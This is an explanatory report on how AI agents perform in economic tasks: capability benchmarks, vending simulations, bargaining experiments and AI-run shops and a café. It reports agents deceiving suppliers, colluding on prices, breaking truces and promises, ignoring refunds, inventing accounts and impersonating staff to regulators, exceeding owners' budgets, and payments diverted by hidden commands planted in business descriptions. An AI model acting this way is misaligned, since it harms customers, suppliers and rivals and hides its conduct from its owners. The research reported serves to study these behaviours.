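By 2026 METR had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a January revision that raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that the suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. A measured horizon of 12 hours might therefore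 really be six or 24.

### Why the two tests give different impressions

The best agent on the Remote Labor Index fails at more than four in five projects, although METR's figures alone might lead someone to expect AI to handle most jobs that take a person a few hours. One reason for the gap is that METR tests mostly programming, at which language models are unusually good, while many freelance projects require an agent to operate design software and judge how the result looks.

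METR's tasks also have clear goals that software can check. METR calls them much "cleaner" than real work, and it found that agents' performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole. An agent's code may pass every automatic test and still be too untidy for a client to use. METR's human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee might need much less time for the same task.

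A time horizon also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, however, success rates do not fall as projects get longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The Center for AI Safety therefore does not calculate a time horizon for these projects.

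Neither test covers a whole job. Projects like those in the index are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could replace the people in those professions (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). An employee also has to find out what needs doing and remember what a customer asked for last month. Epoch AI came closer to testing this when it tried models on its own staff's tasks. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models that failed included the two at the top of Epoch AI's general index of AI capability.

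### AI research inside AI companies

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work. The estimate may be unreliable because it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index was far too generous to new models. However, judging who led a piece of work may be easier than judging its quality.

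Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment. However, The News International reported in November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

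The two companies' figures could both be right. By Amdahl's law, if 26% of the work took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be smaller if experiments had to wait for chips, or larger if AI also helped with the work that people led. In either case, the company chooses the goals, controls the chips and owns the resulting model, so giving AI more autonomy in research mainly strengthens the company.

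### A simulated year of business

Most tasks in these tests end when the agent hands over a result. Running a business also means dealing with the consequences of earlier decisions, such as buying too much stock. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, describes its simulation of this in *Vending-Bench 2*.

The agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to run one vending machine in San Francisco. It searches for suppliers, emails them to negotiate prices and orders goods, which arrive at a storage room. It then moves stock to the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine's location costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. The simulation ends early if the agent fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row.

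Andon Labs made the second version harder after running real vending machines. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the terms after making an attractive offer. Deliveries can arrive late, reliable suppliers can go bankrupt, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent has tools for notes and reminders, which it needs because a simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, usually averaged over five runs, and unsold stock doesn't count toward it.

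Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record scores since the early models and finds a gain of $822 a month. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of $8,018, Opus 4.7 with $10,937 and Opus 5 with $11,182. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Some of the differences between models are small compared with the variation between runs, so Opus 5 may be no better at this than Opus 4.7.

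Newer models do not always earn more. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. Andon Labs also reports the cost of running three of the models but does not deduct it from the score.

| Model | Final balance | Cost of running the model | Balance after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,705 |
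| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $14,324 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,759 |

These costs are tiny compared with the $160,000 or more it would cost to run an agent nonstop at current prices. The vending agent sends only about eight to 16 messages per simulated day. If it had to watch a live shop and answer customers around the clock, computing could easily cost more than one machine earns.

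Epoch AI reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's result. An ordinary manager might make much less, and the comparison leaves out the manager's pay. A manager who made $63,000 and cost $50,000 would leave the owner with $13,000, slightly less than Astra does after its running costs. If the same manager could run ten machines equally well, each machine would leave the owner with $58,000, far more than Astra does.

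### The contest of July 2026

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and compete for the same customers. They can email each other, trade and send money. A round on 24 July 2026 included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because each agent had a human name.

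*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a price agreement that broke down almost at once. The agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others accepted, Sol charged $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales dropped to zero overnight. Opus 5 complained to Sol but declined to report it, and then matched its price. Sol responded by asking the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5, but management never intervened.

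Such agreements are fragile because each seller can profit by breaking them. If three machines each sell 20 bottles a day at $2.15, each makes $13 a day after the cost of the drinks. A machine that charges a cent less and takes all 60 sales makes $38.40, but only until its rivals notice, which may take an AI agent very little time.

Opus 5 also made and broke agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it broke 11 truces across all runs, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi one. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and dividing up the products. It also invented competing offers when negotiating with suppliers.

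TechRepublic gives $11,182 as Opus 5's result in this contest, but Andon Labs' leaderboard shows that this figure comes from the runs in which Opus 5 had no rivals. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives the contest results as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. So Opus 5 came second, and neither breaking truces nor refusing refunds won it the contest. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six contest runs, while Sol, the winner, paid $655.

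The instructions encouraged much of this conduct. They told the agent that its primary goal was to maximise profits and that Andon's fictional company would judge it "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. An honest agent got no credit for a refund, and complaints to management brought only an automatic reply. In one run, Opus 5 saw no clear penalty for ignoring refund requests, so it reasoned that doing so would save money and tokens. The contest is therefore evidence of how a model pursues a narrow goal that people gave it, but it provides little evidence that Opus 5 wants wealth for itself, since the money belonged to the fictional company and the agent could spend it only on the business.

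But instructions cannot fully explain this behavior, because other models behaved differently in the same simulation. Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its contest games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times in September and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and it has the highest score of all, so a model does not have to lie to make money. Training evidently affects how far a model will go to meet its goal.

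The evidence on whether better conduct lowers profits is mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their kind of deception, but also earned less. The deception returned with the next model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a plan to make a rival depend on Fable 5 for supplies so that Fable 5 could dictate the rival's prices. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs.

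Even models that refuse to collude may deceive suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it was paying $1.35 for a soda and told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price the new supplier then matched. On 1,000 sodas, the lie would save the agent's owner $350 at the supplier's expense. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would see better results and might never learn how the agent had achieved them.

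### Customers, law and reputation

Simulated customers follow formulas, and a model may be able to recall them. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set response to price changes. Real customers might change their behavior in ways no paper would describe in advance, such as all switching to a new drink because of something they saw online.

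Knowing it was being tested did not help Fable 5.2, which came twelfth. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also negotiated poorly and missed wholesale discounts by placing only small orders. Its score may therefore underestimate what it could earn in a real business. A score could also overestimate a model's real earnings if the model took risks in the simulation that it would avoid with real money.

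The simulation also leaves out legal consequences. Real competitors who fix prices can face fines, lawsuits and prison, and a supplier can sue a customer who keeps goods without paying. The simulated management's automatic replies gave the agents no reason to expect any of this. In the real world, any lawsuit would probably be against the firm that deployed the agent. That might lead the firm to forbid collusion in its instructions, although regulators have made accusations of collusion over pricing software already on the market.

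A good reputation also earns money over more than one year. A shop that refuses a $3 refund makes a bad decision if it loses a regular customer who would have brought it $50 in profit. The simulation ends after 12 months, so an agent has no reason to protect the business's reputation in the final weeks. Andon Labs has since begun *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real businesses, and the first businesses listed on its page have lost money.

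### Agents that need energy

The vending agents can make mistakes without running out of computing power, but the agents in *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) have to earn the resources that keep them running. The August 2026 experiment used GPT and DeepSeek models in 24 simulated worlds. Each world had six identical agents and lasted up to 25 days.

Each agent started with 38 units of energy. It lost 3 units a day and another 0.08 each time it called the language model. An agent whose energy reached zero dropped out. The only way to create more energy was to solve one of three cybersecurity tasks offered each day, which were worth 14, 22 and 34 units. Agents could message each other, hold elections and give energy away, but Zhang and Shang did not tell them whether to cooperate, keep promises or trade.

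In a separate trial world with no paid work, agents sent 76 public messages but transferred no energy. In the first 12 worlds with paid work, they made 86 transfers. Of these, 34 went to agents that could not cover the next daily charge, and 32 of those gave the recipient enough to do so. Agents across all the worlds also made 20 loans. The comparison suggests that paid work encourages exchange, though one world without work is a very small sample, and two of the 12 worlds with work also had no transfers.

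Agents bargained over access to work. In half of the first 12 worlds, the winner of an election decided who got the day's tasks. In the other half, the winner had only a title and the system assigned tasks at random. When leaders controlled the tasks, they gave more of the work to themselves, and the agents became more unequal, mostly in how much energy they held. There were also fewer days when nobody assigned tasks. One agent promised another a task in return for its vote, won the election and gave all three tasks to others. It later admitted breaking the promise.

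Zhang and Shang then let agents continue even when they had no energy left. Agents made only one transfer in those four worlds, compared with 41 in matching worlds where they needed energy to continue. They still competed for office and offered tasks in exchange for votes. By contrast, removing the instruction to survive hardly changed how often agents helped each other stay in the game. Their behaviour depended more on the actual effect of energy than on how the instructions described it.

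This setup is closer than a vending business to Korinek's model of machines that absorb resources and supply work, because the agents kept what they earned. But in the first 12 worlds, they earned only 944 units of energy, from solving 62 tasks, and used about 3,800 on daily charges and calls to the model. The average agent lasted about 11 days, while an idle agent that made no calls could have lasted 12 on its starting energy.

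## Experiments in which AI agents bargain

Most AI agents that trade do so for a person or a firm, who will want to know how much more a better agent would earn. If better agents reliably get better prices, people who can afford them will gain at the expense of people who can't. Experiments can measure the difference by assigning the same person or item a strong agent in one market and a weak one in another.

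### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market held in the company's San Francisco office in December 2025, in which Claude models bought and sold employees' belongings, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Each of the 69 employees who volunteered received a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Their answers shaped the agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

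Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, and it was an all-Opus one. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants later met to swap the goods. They learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four.

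| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually call an effect significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

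The estimate of two more deals comes from a regression with "person effects", which compares each participant's results across the two mixed markets. Suppose Ana made seven deals with Opus and five with Haiku, while Ben made three with Opus and one with Haiku. Ana owned more desirable things than Ben, but each made two more deals with Opus, so the estimated effect of using Opus instead of Haiku is two deals. The price regression compares sales of the same item in different markets, using 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer from the same seller.

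The mean price was $20.05, so having Opus instead of Haiku earned a seller about 13% more of that price and saved a buyer about 12% of it. The average participant in the real market sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7, so Opus would be worth about $14 to them in total.

Those $14 would come from other participants, because when a seller gets a higher price, the buyer pays it. If everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects would almost cancel. The extra deals could benefit both sides, but Opus users may have taken some of them from Haiku users. The four markets produced 782 deals, an average of about 196 each, and the real all-Opus market produced slightly fewer than that.

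Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. But the regression attributes only $2.45 of a price to the buyer's model, so much of this $5.55 gap probably comes from differences in what the agents traded.

People barely noticed which model they had. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. Anthropic warns that people with worse agents might not realise they are losing out. However, with only 28 people, the ranking cannot rule out that some did notice.

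Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. After Anthropic accounted for this, the difference fell to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2026), in *Agentic Interactions*, reached a different conclusion about instructions. They had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold, and found that results varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other. Who wrote the instructions often mattered more than the information the agents shared. The two studies may be compatible, because Claude interviewed everyone in Project Deal, which could have hidden differences in how well people write instructions.

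Project Deal's participants were colleagues, and one asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want to seem like a haggler. The stakes were low, and both models came from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its stronger model is worth paying for. The regression includes only completed deals, so the estimated price effects could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades. One agent mistakenly bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, and another falsely claimed to be moving into a new home.

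One employee let her agent spend up to $5 on a gift for itself, and it bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Anthropic keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf. The agent could buy them only because a person gave it permission and the money.

### Other models and larger simulations

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found that stronger models bargain better. They had nine models negotiate simulated sales of 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both the buyer and the seller knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, some too small for any sensible deal.

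When a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, played both sides, the buyer got 6% off the retail price. Replacing the seller with GPT-3.5 cut the average sale price by 14%. Replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the price by only 1% to 2%. The retail price probably protected the weak buyers, since even one that didn't haggle could usually pay that price and miss only the 6% discount. In Project Deal, a used bike had no posted retail price that could have protected a weak buyer in this way.

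A 14% price cut can wipe out a seller's profit. If goods cost a shop $80 and normally sell for $94, the cut reduces its profit from $14 to less than $1.

Some agents also broke their owners' limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, went over budget in 12% of cases and sold below cost in 8%. Some buyer agents with large budgets revealed them and then agreed to pay more than the retail price. Others kept haggling until the 30-round limit, even after the seller had named a final price. The models Zhu and colleagues tested are now old, but a richer customer could still lose money if an agent treats a large budget as a reason to stop bargaining.

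In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested whether a stronger model also wins against models from other developers. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how much demand to expect, the seller did not, and they bargained over both a quantity and a payment.

Stronger models made better deals overall. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. Among one developer's models, the stronger one also took a larger share of the gains. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 38% of the gains and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35%. But Alibaba's best Qwen model, though highly capable, kept only 27% when it sold to other developers' best models. A firm could therefore pay for a very capable agent and still get poor prices.

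Liang and Xu told each agent how much it would lose from delay, and these instructions explained 90% of the differences in shares that their design produced. Telling an agent that it loses little by waiting may change which offers it accepts, while asking it to be tough may mostly change its tone.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents could work out what their opponents valued but did not reliably use this to get better deals, and that opening offers largely decided the outcome. This fits an example from Project Deal, in which Opus first asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid, while Haiku asked $40 and got $35. If opening offers matter this much, an owner could partly make up for an agent's weakness by choosing its first price.

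### AI against human negotiators

Most people who bargain with an AI agent in the next few years may not have an agent of their own. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 against students who had just taken a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In 68 sessions about the price of a property, GPT-5 was the buyer and took 60.3% of the gains on average. If the buyer would pay up to $600,000 and the seller would accept as little as $500,000, that share means a price of $539,700, which is $10,300 less than an even split.

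GPT-5 had no such advantage in 40 negotiations over a job offer with several terms. The students, who had received extra coaching for this task, took 53.8% of the gains, but the difference was not significant. When price is the only term, one side's gain is the other's loss. With several terms, each side can give up something it cares little about, so there is more to gain from cooperation.

*PieArena* also tested software that made models track the other side's aims and plan each round. Weak models improved a lot and the strongest only a little, which could narrow the gap between cheap and expensive agents. In contests between models, those that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share.

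AI's advantage over people in bargaining is recent. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that GPT-4o did about as well as people in a game where three players trade coloured chips, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of game to study what happens when people can choose to use AI. The 243 participants played one game with an AI adviser, one with a coach that commented on their proposals, and one with a delegate that could act for them. All three ran on the same model. Only access to the delegate significantly increased a group's total gains, yet 44% of participants preferred the adviser and 19% the delegate. With an adviser or a coach, people often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions, and the resulting trades were worse.

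The delegates proposed trades that benefited both sides, so the gains of players who were not using them also rose, by 21.6%. An agent can therefore enrich its owner without making anyone else poorer, at least in a game where people miss many good trades.

### How a 13% edge adds up

A 13% better price is worth little to someone who seldom haggles. A household that sells 20 items a year at $20 each would gain $52, or $2.60 per item. A capable agent currently costs $18 to $45 an hour, so if it spent ten extra minutes on each item, it would add $3 to $7.50 in costs per item, more than the gain.

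A dealer could gain much more. Suppose she sells $10,000 of stock every month and just breaks even. An agent that gets 13% more for each item would earn her $1,300 a month, or $15,600 a year, before the cost of the agent. If she reinvested the gains in stock each month, the $10,000 would grow to about $43,000 in a year (1.13^12 ≈ 4.33). She could then afford a better agent, which could increase both her advantage and her wealth further.

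This assumes that she keeps finding customers with weaker agents and no other offers. Suppose each item costs her $20, including expenses, and her agent can persuade a customer to pay $22.60. A second dealer with the same costs could undercut her, and the price would fall towards $20. Even a customer's agent that bargained badly could get the lower price by asking both dealers.

Even a simple comparison between sellers has been hard for agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study how agents choose between sellers. In the larger version of the market, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating, and a purchase that lacked either was worth nothing. The customers' agents had to search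 for businesses, ask about prices and amenities, and pay.

When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Businesses that answered first were 10 to 30 times as likely to win the sale as those that answered third. In such a market, the dealer in the example could keep her $22.60 price by replying a second before her rival.

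Customers' gains fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a small fraction of the businesses. Some agents were also easy to manipulate. Businesses could put fake awards or hidden commands in their descriptions, and the commands often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick. Bansal and colleagues suggest that some of these problems come from the design of the market, and an owner could require an agent to collect three offers before paying.

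Agents may also buy from too few sellers. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compared simulated markets for expert services with an earlier experiment on people. A larger share of the agents than of the people took part, but the agents' trade was concentrated among far fewer experts.

Sellers' agents affect the result too. In simulations in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), customers' share of the gains ranged from 0% to 96%, depending partly on which models set the prices. Customers would benefit little from competition if the sellers' agents fixed prices together, as some did in the vending simulations.

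### Cheap agents for people who bargain badly

People already bargain on unequal terms, so a fair comparison for AI agents is today's markets, not perfectly equal ones. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents could greatly reduce transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a trading partner, agreeing on terms and checking that the other side keeps to them. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who used these costs to explain why firms exist.

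Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to draw on the experience of millions of transactions and give each user the bargaining power of a frequent trader. This would help a family that buys a house once a decade from a seller whose estate agent does such deals every week. AI agents could also avoid contracts that let companies profit from customers' mistakes, such as phone plans that don't match customers' usage. Because AI agents cost little to run, they can negotiate with many landlords at once and start months before a user needs to move.

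Low costs would also make small disputes worth pursuing. Suppose a bank wrongly charges a customer $20, and an hour on the phone gives her an even chance of getting it back. The call would recover $10 on average, so she may well not make it. If an agent can make the complaint for $1, it is worth trying even with a one in ten chance of success.

The haggling simulations give this argument some support. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, two of the weakest buying agents still got about 3% off the retail price from a strong seller. A person who now pays the retail price would gain from using such an agent, even though someone with a strong agent would get 6% off. But shops might raise retail prices once they expected every customer to haggle, and people without agents would then pay more.

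A neutral AI go-between could also help both sides of a negotiation. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. For half of the pairs, an AI then interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted. Participants adopted the new deal 87% of the time and were more satisfied than pairs without a go-between. The AI rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that people had missed, perhaps because they could safely reveal more once they had settled the price.

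Shahidi and colleagues don't claim that easier bargaining would improve every market. If agents can send thousands of job applications or complaints, recipients may be unable to pick out the serious ones. Firms may make their prices harder to compare, or use what an agent reveals to charge each customer as much as possible. Price differences between sellers persisted after the internet made searching much easier, though many economists had expected them to disappear.

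The outcome also depends on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A lent agent may know the platform's products better, but it may also steer people towards whatever earns the platform most. An agent that works only for its user could compare several platforms. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could greatly reduce platforms' power over people. This gives platforms a reason to block such agents, and some already do.

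The price of good agents is also uncertain. Competition between developers should keep it low, but if agents bargain better with more computing power, people will spend more on them when the stakes are high. A 1% better price on a $400,000 house saves the buyer $4,000, so a rich buyer could sensibly spend far more on an agent than most tenants could.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* discusses two remedies that others have proposed: giving everyone a basic agent, and certifying agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. Certification might work for used bikes, where there are plenty of buyers and sellers. It would help a tenant less if the only landlord with a suitable flat had a much better agent.

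## Real businesses and purchases handed to AI agents

Since 2025, a few companies have let AI agents run shops, a café and online businesses with real money. Most of these businesses have lost money, and the agents were only partly to blame. An agent that gets good prices can still lose money by stocking goods that nobody wants.

### Project Vend

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, looked for products online and talked to customers on Slack. It was told to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, also acted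 as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The steepest loss came from metal cubes. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost.

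Customers also persuaded the agent to give them discount codes and free goods. When one customer questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of its customers, the agent agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. At the end of March it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered this episode.

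By December 2025 the shop had a second machine in San Francisco and branches in Anthropic's New York and London offices, and weeks with a loss had become rare, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic had switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It had also given the agent software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost.

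New procedures also helped. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent was instructed to research the price and delivery time before answering. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes. The models, tools and procedures all changed over the same months, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Any shop could cheaply copy the procedures if they caused most of the improvement, but if the models did, their developer could charge for it.

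Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but it tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses, an example of the problem Hadfield and Koh raise about copies making correlated mistakes. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, was more useful because it had a separate job.

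People still had to approve every purchase because the agent had no access to a payment system. Staff also stopped some bad decisions. When an engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large amount of onions, the shopkeeper and its boss were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a customer as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

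These were small businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of a little over $14,000, or about $2,000 each. But Andon Labs considers running this kind of business a nearly solved problem. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted in June 2026 that people could do much better than the agent at Anthropic's office (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

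### A shop with employees

Andon Labs then tried businesses that need staff and premises. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease, gave the agent $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit (Stan, 2026, *The AI store manager fired its first human*). Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, commissioned a mural, set the prices and opening hours, and stocked the shelves with books, candles, prints and games. It watched the shop through security cameras and could make phone calls.

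Luna also hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that nobody's income depends on an AI's judgement alone.

One of the shop's workers was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. Luna gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but the worker kept arriving late. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. People raised the question of dismissal and made the final decision, although news reports described this as an AI firing someone.

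By August the shop had made sales but no profit. It was under little pressure to make one. An employee told Axios, in *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, that its backers had promised to cover the rent and running costs for three years and that the staff were not pushing sales. The reporter thought most of the goods were probably available on Amazon. In September Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated a local news report that the shop had no customers during a visit and was losing money fast.

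### The Stockholm café

The same month that Andon Market opened, another Andon Labs agent, Mona, opened a café in Stockholm. Mona ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). The agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas on LinkedIn, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries and other wholesalers. The baristas made the coffee and took instructions from Mona on Slack.

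Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that the café took in about $5,700 in its first weeks, but that less than $5,000 of the budget remained by early May. Some of the spending was probably necessary to set up the café, but some was not, such as 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a business with a handful of employees. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators.

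A reporter who visited in June saw a screen showing 18,486 kronor left from a starting stake of 300,000, a loss of 94%. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) puts the stake at about $28,000, so the earlier figure of $21,000 may not have covered everything. By then Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5 to compare the two. A barista said the new model checked the stock down to the last box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. The shop had no buns on the day of the visit because the agent had not ordered any. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody was there to unlock the door.

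In November the café was still losing money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days the model cost as much to run as the café took in, or more. The main problem was that so few sales could not cover staff wages, even if the model were free. If nine customers spend $8 each, the café takes in $72, which is less than three hours of pay for a barista who costs $25 an hour.

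### Agents told only to make money

Andon Labs chose the kind of business for its shop and its café. Other trials have let agents choose the business or given them an existing product to grow. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours, $350 and full control of a computer to grow a live iPhone app with 61 users. It made several sound changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app gained five users and no new revenue. The trial lost $447. About $100 of that came from the agent's funds, and most of the rest was probably the cost of the model.

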